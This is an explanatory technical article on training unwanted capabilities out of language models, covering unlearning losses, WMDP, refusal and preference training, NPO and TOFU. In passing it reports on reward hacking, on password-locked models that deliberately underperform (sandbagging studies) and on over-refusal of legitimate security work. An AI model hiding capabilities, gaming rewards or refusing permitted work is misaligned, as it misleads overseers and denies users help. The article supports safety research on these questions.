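# Removing unwanted capabilities from AI models by gradient-based training

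## What it means to train a capability out of a model

Capability removal is the practice of taking an unwanted ability out of an AI model while leaving its other abilities in place. A capability is a model's ability to perform a particular type of task, including tasks that depend on particular knowledge, such as translating Finnish or advising on how to grow a dangerous virus. Companies train large models on very broad collections of text, and the models acquire wanted and unwanted abilities together. Gradient-based removal trains the model further, using the same procedure that gave it the unwanted ability, but this time to remove that ability.

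A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the function again. The function consists of a series of layers, and the numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt.

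Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. One gradient step moves all the weights a small distance against the gradient to lower the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

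To train a capability out of a model, a developer writes a loss that is low when the capability is gone and the model's other capabilities are intact, then takes gradient steps to reduce that loss. The developer can't directly delete what the model knows about viruses, for example, because the weights don't store that knowledge as passages of text.

### The optimisation problem

The developer needs two collections of examples. The forget set stands for the capability to remove, and the retain set stands for what the model should still be able to do. A frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, serves as the point of comparison. Call its weights $\theta_0$, and write $L_F(\theta)$ and $L_R(\theta)$ for the average cross-entropy of a model with weights $\theta$ on the forget set and the retain set. The model should become worse at predicting the forget set, and at most slightly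 worse at predicting the retain set:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L_F(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_R(\theta) \le L_R(\theta_0) + \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much damage training may do. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) sets it as a share of the reference model's retain loss. If that loss starts at 2.0 and the developer tolerates a 5% increase, training may raise it to at most 2.1.

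Plain gradient descent has no means of obeying a limit. The standard remedy, the Lagrangian, turns the limit into a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on every unit of retain loss above it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -L_F(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl(L_R(\theta) - L_R(\theta_0) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

Neither $L_R(\theta_0)$ nor $\varepsilon$ depends on $\theta$, so neither affects the gradient. For a fixed $\lambda$, what remains is $-L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta)$, a weighted sum of two losses. With a step size $\eta$, each gradient step becomes

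$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(\nabla L_F(\theta) - \lambda \nabla L_R(\theta)\bigr)$$

A small $\lambda$ favours forgetting and a large one favours retention. Many methods fix it by hand, but Entesari and colleagues adjust it during training: $\lambda$ rises while the retain loss is above a set limit and falls, possibly to zero, while the loss is below it. They argue that the reference model already does well on the retain set, so training with a fixed weight keeps lowering the retain loss when it only needs to hold it steady, which encourages overfitting and interferes with forgetting. The proof that the weighted problem has the same optimum as the original one requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so in practice adjusting $\lambda$ this way is a sensible heuristic.

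Other methods handle the same trade-off differently. *SAUL* (2026) minimises the retain loss while keeping the forget loss above a set minimum. *GRIN+* (2026), a method for medical data, looks for the smallest change to the weights that raises the forget loss by at least one set amount and the retain loss by at most another. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) splits the retain set and trains in two stages. The first stage holds the loss on loosely related examples at its original value. The second handles examples that closely resemble the forget set, where a step that harms performance on one set tends to harm it on the other. These choices determine which quantity the developer commits to in advance. A minimum forget loss suits a developer who has to show that a hazard is gone, while a limit on the retain loss suits one who needs to preserve a product's performance.

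Negated cross-entropy is the simplest forget loss, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can push it up forever. Most methods use a different forget loss but still add it to a retain loss. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for example, weights the retain loss and computes both losses from activations instead of next-token probabilities.

### WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues also built the test that much of this research uses. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because a public list of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, the questions cover precursors, neighbours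 and components of the hazardous knowledge. For example, questions about research on enhancing known pathogens stand in for questions about creating new ones.

Li and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on the proxy questions probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, but a model that does well may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. They had one way to check the proxy against the hazardous knowledge it represents. While writing the questions, they had set aside 122 on biosecurity as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after an attempt at removal.

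MMLU is the usual test of what a model should keep. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, mostly from practice exams that were free online. Random guessing again scores 25%. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. The tester takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Li and colleagues score WMDP in nearly the same way.

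Zephyr-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues tested, began at 63.7% on the biology part of WMDP, 44.0% on the cyber part and 58.1% on MMLU. An ideal edit would lower both WMDP scores to 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged. Even then, the model could have damage that MMLU doesn't detect. MMLU covers so many subjects that a model could lose all its knowledge of virology with little change in its average score. It also tests knowledge, not fluency. One older method that Li and colleagues tried left Zephyr-7B with 51.2% on MMLU, but its score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

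### Control through data, learning and the surrounding system

Changing a finished model's weights is one of several ways to control its capabilities. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort the options into three layers. Data-based control changes what the model trains on, learning-based control changes the weights or activations by solving an optimisation problem, and system-based control puts safeguards around the model without changing it.

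Data filtering, the simplest form of data-based control, leaves the unwanted material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) applied it to dual-use biology and found general capabilities unaffected. But as Anthropic points out, filtering yields one model with a fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants a second version for vetted virologists has to train a second model. System-based control can give different users different access to the same model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, both of which retained the hazardous ability. Claude Fable 5, for the public, passed flagged cyber and biology requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, had the cyber safeguards lifted.

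Siddiqui and colleagues write that one advantage of the learning layer is that it can often work with "poor recall but high precision" in identifying the relevant data. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a training corpus teach a capability, and a search finds 100 of them with hardly any false positives. Precision is high because nearly everything found is relevant, but recall is only 10% because the search missed the other 900. If the developer filters out what the search found, the model still learns the capability from the remaining 900. A removal method instead uses the 100 as examples of what to remove. If documents on one subject draw on shared weights and activations, an edit that breaks the model's handling of the 100 should also break its handling of the other 900. Precision has to be high because every harmless document in the forget set trains the model against something the developer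 wanted to keep.

The evidence partly supports the claim. Li and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on scientific papers and never on the WMDP questions, and its biology score still fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. But the question writers had used those papers as sources, so the test was close to the training material. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unlearning methods struggled without access to all the relevant data. Training that affects knowledge beyond the identified documents can also remove knowledge that nobody wanted removed. The same training sharply lowered the model's scores on introductory virology and computer security.

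### Suppression and removal

A model that scores 25% on WMDP may have either lost the knowledge or kept it and stopped producing it. In the second case, called suppression, the model no longer shows the capability although its weights still support it.

Google DeepMind's "gold standard" for removing a capability, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that restoring it should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never developed it. The difficulty can be measured in examples, gradient steps or computing time. If an hour of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) restores an ability that a model without it would need weeks to learn, the weights still held most of that ability. Google DeepMind also values partial progress that makes restoration harder without meeting the standard.

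By this measure, Siddiqui and colleagues classify training on refusals and on human preferences mostly as suppression. Steering a model's activations while it runs can only suppress a capability, since the weights never change. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove what the model learned from the forget set or the subject it represents, but several groups have recovered supposedly unlearned abilities. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that standard tests suggested the information was gone, but reworded questions and strategic prompts indicated otherwise.

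Researchers use "removal" and "suppression" in different ways. Google DeepMind calls the field "capability suppression" and treats full removal as the limiting case. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" for erasing the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters and "suppression" for methods that act on its outputs. It attributes much of the confusion about unlearning to treating the two as interchangeable. Removal in this paper's sense depends on which data influenced the weights, whereas Google DeepMind's standard is how much effort an attacker would need to recover the capability.

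### From deleting records to deleting subjects

That difference goes back to the origin of unlearning in privacy. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the idea in 2015, and new privacy laws gave it a purpose. When a person asks a company to delete their data, a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. The ideal result is easy to define here. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset and $z$ the record, it is a model such as $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus z)$, retrained from scratch without the record. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this naive retraining and lists its drawbacks: heavy computation, long delays and the need to have kept the original data. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result with fewer of these drawbacks.

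Retraining is the ideal because the new model never saw the record, so no influence of the record can remain. It also gives researchers a baseline. Two training runs on the same data never produce quite the same model, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with a population of retrained ones. It finds that models which pass output tests often still differ internally from any retrained model. Researchers can also use retraining to judge how much forgetting to aim for. Entesari and colleagues observe that a model retrained on the retain set alone does not reach the extreme forgetting that some methods aim for.

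Researchers then moved from single records and facts to broader concepts, such as a fictional universe, and by 2024 Li and colleagues were trying to remove whole fields of hazardous knowledge. The formula loses its meaning for targets this broad, because nobody can say what to subtract from $\mathcal{D}$. A manual on enhancing pathogens clearly belongs in the forget set, but a textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells also contributes to the capability, and a lesson in laboratory arithmetic does too, to a lesser degree. Each choice of what to remove defines a different retrained model, and some of those models might have the capability anyway. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that dual-use abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, and they conclude that unlearning is better suited to deleting data than to controlling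 capabilities.

Google DeepMind's standard avoids part of this problem because it judges a model by the resources an attacker must spend to get the capability, which requires no list of documents. But it compares that amount with what the attacker would need to spend on "a model that never developed the capability", and someone has to build or imagine that model. Researchers who build one usually train it on filtered data, so they must still decide what to filter.

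### Served models and public weights

How thoroughly a developer needs to remove a capability depends on who holds the weights. When a company serves a model from its own computers, users can prompt the model and may be able to fine-tune it through the company's interface, but they cannot access the weights directly. The company can screen requests, close accounts and, as Li and colleagues suggest, repeat unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before it answers anyone. Suppression that withstands prompting is very useful here.

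Removing a capability also lets developers offer different versions of a model to different people. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals, the full model, so that defenders can still use the removed capabilities. Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. During training, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It also added safeguards that block high-risk requests and opened a verification programme for security professionals.

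Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone can copy them, fine-tune them in private and remove the surrounding safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can often undo protections added late in training with few resources. Google DeepMind's standard is the right one here because it measures how hard it is to restore a removed capability through further training, and an attacker with the weights can do that training. Li and colleagues exclude this kind of recovery, called relearning, from the threats their method addresses. Siddiqui and colleagues expect control of the training data to be the most robust defence for open models. The same risks apply to a served model if its weights are stolen, because the thief can modify them just as freely.

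### Two objections

Siddiqui and colleagues answer the objection that a well-aligned model, one that reliably follows human intentions and values, needs no separate control of its capabilities because it will decline to misuse them. They reply that alignment depends on context, while capability control sets limits that hold in every context. A request that is fine in a classroom can be dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. This reply is convincing for current served models, and it has some force even for an ideally aligned model, which still could not verify who was asking. The case is stronger for models with public weights, since an attacker can remove their alignment with further training. Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that spreading control over several layers reduces performance less than relying on alignment training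 alone, but this rests on a conjecture about the source of the performance loss, which they do not measure.

The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove a hazardous part without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult, but answer that making attacks harder is worthwhile in itself, because most real attackers have limited resources. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because making attacks harder does not reduce the loss of capabilities that the developer meant to keep.

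The evidence on whether a capability can be removed without harming others differs by capability. O'Brien and colleagues could leave dual-use biology out of a model's training without a general loss, which suggests that specialised factual knowledge is fairly easy to separate. Cyber skill seems harder to separate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but that it still improved substantially at them because it became more capable in general. Quartz (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, but turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. Some of the gap in exploits may reflect Mythos 5's greater overall strength, but the near-tie in finding vulnerabilities is harder to account for that way. Spotting a flaw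 in a program depends largely on understanding the program, so a developer who set out to remove the first skill would also have to weaken the second.

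## Training on refusals and preferences

Most companies that offer a language model to the public limit what it will do by training it on how to respond. In refusal training, the model learns from written refusals to requests it should decline. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other. Both are part of post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. These methods can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request without removing the knowledge needed to fulfill it.

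### Refusal training

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and the reply $y$ that the developer wants. If the prompt asks how to make a virus more contagious, the reply might be "I can't help with that, but I can explain how vaccines against it work." The loss is the cross-entropy of the reply, added up over its $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

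Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of the reply, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier reply tokens $y_{<t}$. Researchers call this training method supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

Each gradient step makes the refusal more likely after that prompt. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so other openings become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9, and the first token of a real answer a probability of 0.60. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.98 and 0.01, the loss on the refusal's first token falls to 0.02 and almost no gradient remains. The rest of the real answer never entered the loss. The model's predictions after the answer's first few words may shift a little, because all its predictions share the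 same weights, but the loss doesn't measure that shift.

The developer also needs examples of harmless prompts with helpful replies, which serve as a retain set. Without them, a model that refused everything would have a very low loss. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the developer has to know which requests the model should refuse, then rely on it to generalise from the examples to requests that aren't in the training data.

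### Preference training

People often find it easier to choose the better of two replies than to write a good one. Preference training uses such choices. Each prompt $x$ has a preferred reply $y_w$ ("win") and a dispreferred reply $y_l$ ("lose"). For a dangerous request, $y_w$ would be a refusal and $y_l$ a real answer.

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score $r(x,y)$. Its loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the other. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely:

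$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's replies have drifted from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Siddiqui and colleagues point to two weaknesses. The reward model may score replies inaccurately when requests differ from those in its training data, and the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

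Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": a factor that depends only on the prompt rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, known as DPO. It uses the gain of each reply, $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which compares the probability that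 the model now gives to the whole reply with the probability that the reference model gave it. For one pair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\bigl[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The loss falls when the preferred reply gains on the dispreferred one, and $\beta$ now scales how much each gain counts. With $\beta = 0.1$, a refusal and a real answer might move like this:

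| | Refusal ($y_w$) | Real answer ($y_l$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.693 |
| After training, both move | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.377 |
| After training, only the refusal moves | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.377 |

Whole replies usually have far smaller probabilities than these, but only the ratios matter. In the second row, the refusal has become 50 times more likely and the answer 50 times less likely. In the third, the refusal has become 2,500 times more likely and the answer is as likely as before.

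The gradient pushes the probability of the refusal up and that of the answer down, weighted by how badly the model still ranks the pair. In this example the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.31, and it approaches zero as the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate. Negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, keeps only the part of the loss that applies to the dispreferred response.

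### Why the knowledge remains

Neither loss measures the model's knowledge. In the third row of the table, the loss falls while the real answer stays exactly as likely as before. Even when the answer becomes less likely, the change can be confined to its first token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making the first token 50 times less likely makes the whole answer 50 times less likely, even if every later prediction stays the same.

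The exact solution leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reward model gives equally low scores to a correct and a wrong answer to a dangerous question, both get the same factor. A correct answer that was 30 times more likely than the wrong one in the reference model is therefore still 30 times more likely after ideal preference training. This fits what Rafailov and colleagues wanted from the method, whose examples include a model that should be aware of a common misconception but not assert it.

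Measurements on real models mostly agree. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared 26 models' answers to opinion survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa with the answers of the people surveyed. They could follow one model, OLMo-32B, through the stages of post-training. It refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, where 1 is a perfect match. Across the models, the answers they were about to give when they refused were slightly closer to the survey data than the answers they gave freely. However, the sensitive set had only 29 questions, and knowing what people think is quite different from knowing how to do something dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says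 that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge, but that the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that core reasoning is always unchanged.

### Password-locked models

A more direct test is to hide a skill on purpose and measure how much training it takes to bring it back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek, for instance, learned to write programs as badly as Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. The experimenters can use the password to confirm that the skill is still there. When an ordinary model fails at a task and then succeeds after fine-tuning, nobody can be sure whether the fine-tuning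 uncovered the skill or taught it.

The group then fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others. When the group had no good solutions and could only mark the model's own attempts right or wrong, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the programming skill. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little success to reinforce.

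Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether the lock was weak only because they had added it late. They trained very small models from scratch with the lock in the training data. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small.

The result has held up on larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (December 2025) tested locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in all of them, whereas training on other tasks did not. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the model whose lock they traced most closely, accuracy stayed low until one internal quantity crossed a threshold and then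 jumped, as expected if the skill were intact but switched off. They still consider fine-tuning the most reliable way to recover such a skill by changing the weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) also treats training on a few correct demonstrations as a strong method.

As Taylor and colleagues warn, a hidden skill is probably easier to recover in locked models than in other models. Part of the locking data has the model practise the skill, so training maintains it. Refusal training provides no such practice, but it also has no loss term that reduces the skill, and it uses the same supervised loss as locking.

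### What these methods do well

For a served model, the developer may only need to suppress an unwanted capability. Training on refusals and preferences fits into the post-training that the developer has to do anyway. DPO needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new replies generated during training.

Unlike removal, refusal and preference training can also take account of context. Both losses depend on the prompt, so a model can learn to explain to a student how a virus enters a cell, and to decline when someone asks for help making the virus better at it. Removing the knowledge would also stop the model from helping the student. Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where it says that removing a dangerous capability would be ideal but may harm beneficial uses too much to be practical. It adds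 that refusal training has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, given harmful requests in seven languages, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time with no system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before the conversation) and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product. Both tests left out the extra safeguards that surround the model in use. These rates are adequate for many kinds of everyday misuse, but not on their own for preventing help with a biological weapon, where one failure could matter and a determined user can try many times.

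### Over-refusal

A model that learns to refuse from examples will also refuse some harmless requests that resemble those examples. In the same tests, the instructions in the system prompt made the models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Fable 5.1's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. Training can have the same effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have answered.

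Rates this low may partly reflect easy prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put prompts from ten public tests to six commercial models in August 2026 and found that the classic tests of over-refusal left little room for models to improve. A good result on such a test is weak evidence of how a model will handle harder requests.

Specialists run into the problem more than most users, because they use the vocabulary of attacks in their ordinary work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% when it didn't. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often. So although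 the loss allows a model to learn fine distinctions of context, these models had learned a cruder rule, something close to refusing requests that sound like attacks.

A high refusal rate doesn't mean good judgement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model that best separated risky prompts from benign ones had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Some of the variation in refusal rates has little to do with training. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model.

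### Does restricting capabilities cause the alignment tax?

Safety training can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. Researchers call the loss the alignment tax, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that when safety training lowers a model's score on general tests, most of the loss comes from restricting capabilities and little from teaching the model to follow human intentions. Their main evidence is over-refusal, which they attribute to the restrictions rather than to a failure to understand what the user wants. They concede that the source of the loss is hard to isolate because current post-training mixes the two so thoroughly.

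Other findings are consistent with the conjecture but do not settle it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more general ability the safer it became. By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to a model's pretraining data to make it better aligned had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

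Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, come closer to isolating how much restriction reduces helpfulness. They compared four models with copies whose refusal mechanism they had disabled, using harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and had another model judge which reply was more helpful. On the hardest borderline prompts, refusals explained most of the loss of helpfulness. On the easier ones, the two versions refused about equally often, but the safety-trained models still lost comparisons, mainly because their answers were less complete and less usable. Counting refusals therefore understates the loss. The study did not measure how much the rest of alignment training reduces helpfulness, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

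A proper test would start from one pretrained model and train three versions with equal amounts of data and computing. One would learn only to follow instructions and intentions, another only the restrictions, and the third both. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, which could serve as the first. The developer would then score every version on ordinary tasks and, separately, on harmless requests close to the restricted subjects. If the restrictions lower scores on ordinary tasks by more than the instruction training does, the conjecture is right. If they lower scores only near the restricted subjects, the harm is mostly over-refusal and guarded answers, which better examples might fix. Sorting the training data would be the hard part, since a refusal to help a poisoner is both a restriction and a sign of good values. Under Siddiqui and colleagues' distinction,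 it should count as a restriction only if the model ought to refuse in every context.

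## Lowering the probability of unwanted answers

The losses for refusals and preferences can fall without making a dangerous answer less likely. A more direct approach is to include the unwanted answer in the loss and train until the model rarely gives it. This easily lowers the answer's probability, but it is much harder to make training stop at that point, before it damages the rest of the model.

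### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. For a prompt $x$ with an unwanted answer $y$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the negated cross-entropy of the answer. The model learned the answer by gradient descent, so steps in the opposite direction should undo the learning. In practice, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, report, the model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

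A linear softmax classifier is simple enough to show the cause. It has a list of weights $\theta_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and turns an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j \cdot x}}$$

For the unwanted answer $y$, the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to $\theta_y$ is $(1-p_y)\,x$. Each step of gradient ascent therefore subtracts $\eta\,(1-p_y)\,x$ from $\theta_y$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When the classifier gives the unwanted answer a probability of 0.9, the factor $1-p_y$ is only 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 0.99, and at 0.0001 it is 0.9999. The steps are therefore smallest while the answer is likely and largest once the classifier has practically stopped giving it. From then on, every step lowers the answer's score by about the same amount. In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks to zero as the probability of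 the right answer approaches 1, so the steps get smaller.

The last layer of a language model is a classifier of this kind, with tokens as the answers, and the model uses the layers beneath it for every prediction. Training steps that cause no further forgetting still change those shared weights. For a two-answer version of the classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

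When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove a very small forget set, the results were best at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. A developer could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict the right step in other cases.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds the missing brake. It starts from the DPO loss, which compares how much a preferred and a dispreferred reply have gained on the reference model. A forget set contains only dispreferred replies, so Zhang and colleagues drop the other term, leaving $-\log\sigma(-\beta \log r)$. Here $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is the temperature parameter. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ and writing out $\sigma$ gives

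$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + r^{\beta}\bigr)$$

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $\log r$ is just the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight changes as follows:

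| $\log r$ | Answer's probability relative to the reference model | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| −10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| −50 | about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.013 | 0.13 |

The ratios look extreme because they apply to whole answers. In an answer of 20 tokens, $\log r = -10$ means that each token is on average still 61% as likely as before, and $\log r = -50$ means 8%. By that point the gradient is almost zero and the loss is close to its lower bound of zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound.

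$\beta$ controls how soon the weight starts to slow training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any $r$, so the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a fixed $\beta$ above zero, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance the two-answer classifier's parameters move grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Between step 100 and step 10,000, that distance grows 100-fold under gradient ascent, while the logarithm only doubles.

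### The TOFU experiments

Most tests of these methods use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, who are invented so that a model can only know about them from this dataset. The tester fine-tunes a model on all 200, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. A second model, trained without those authors, shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

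Forget quality compares the edited model with this retrained one. For each question, the tester computes how probable wrong answers are under each model, relative to a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios follow the same distribution, and its p-value is the score. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is lenient because it only requires that the test not detect a difference between the models. The other score, model utility, combines performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

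Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta. When they removed 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's utility. After tuning the weight of the retain term, they could remove 50% or 90% of the authors with forget quality still above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

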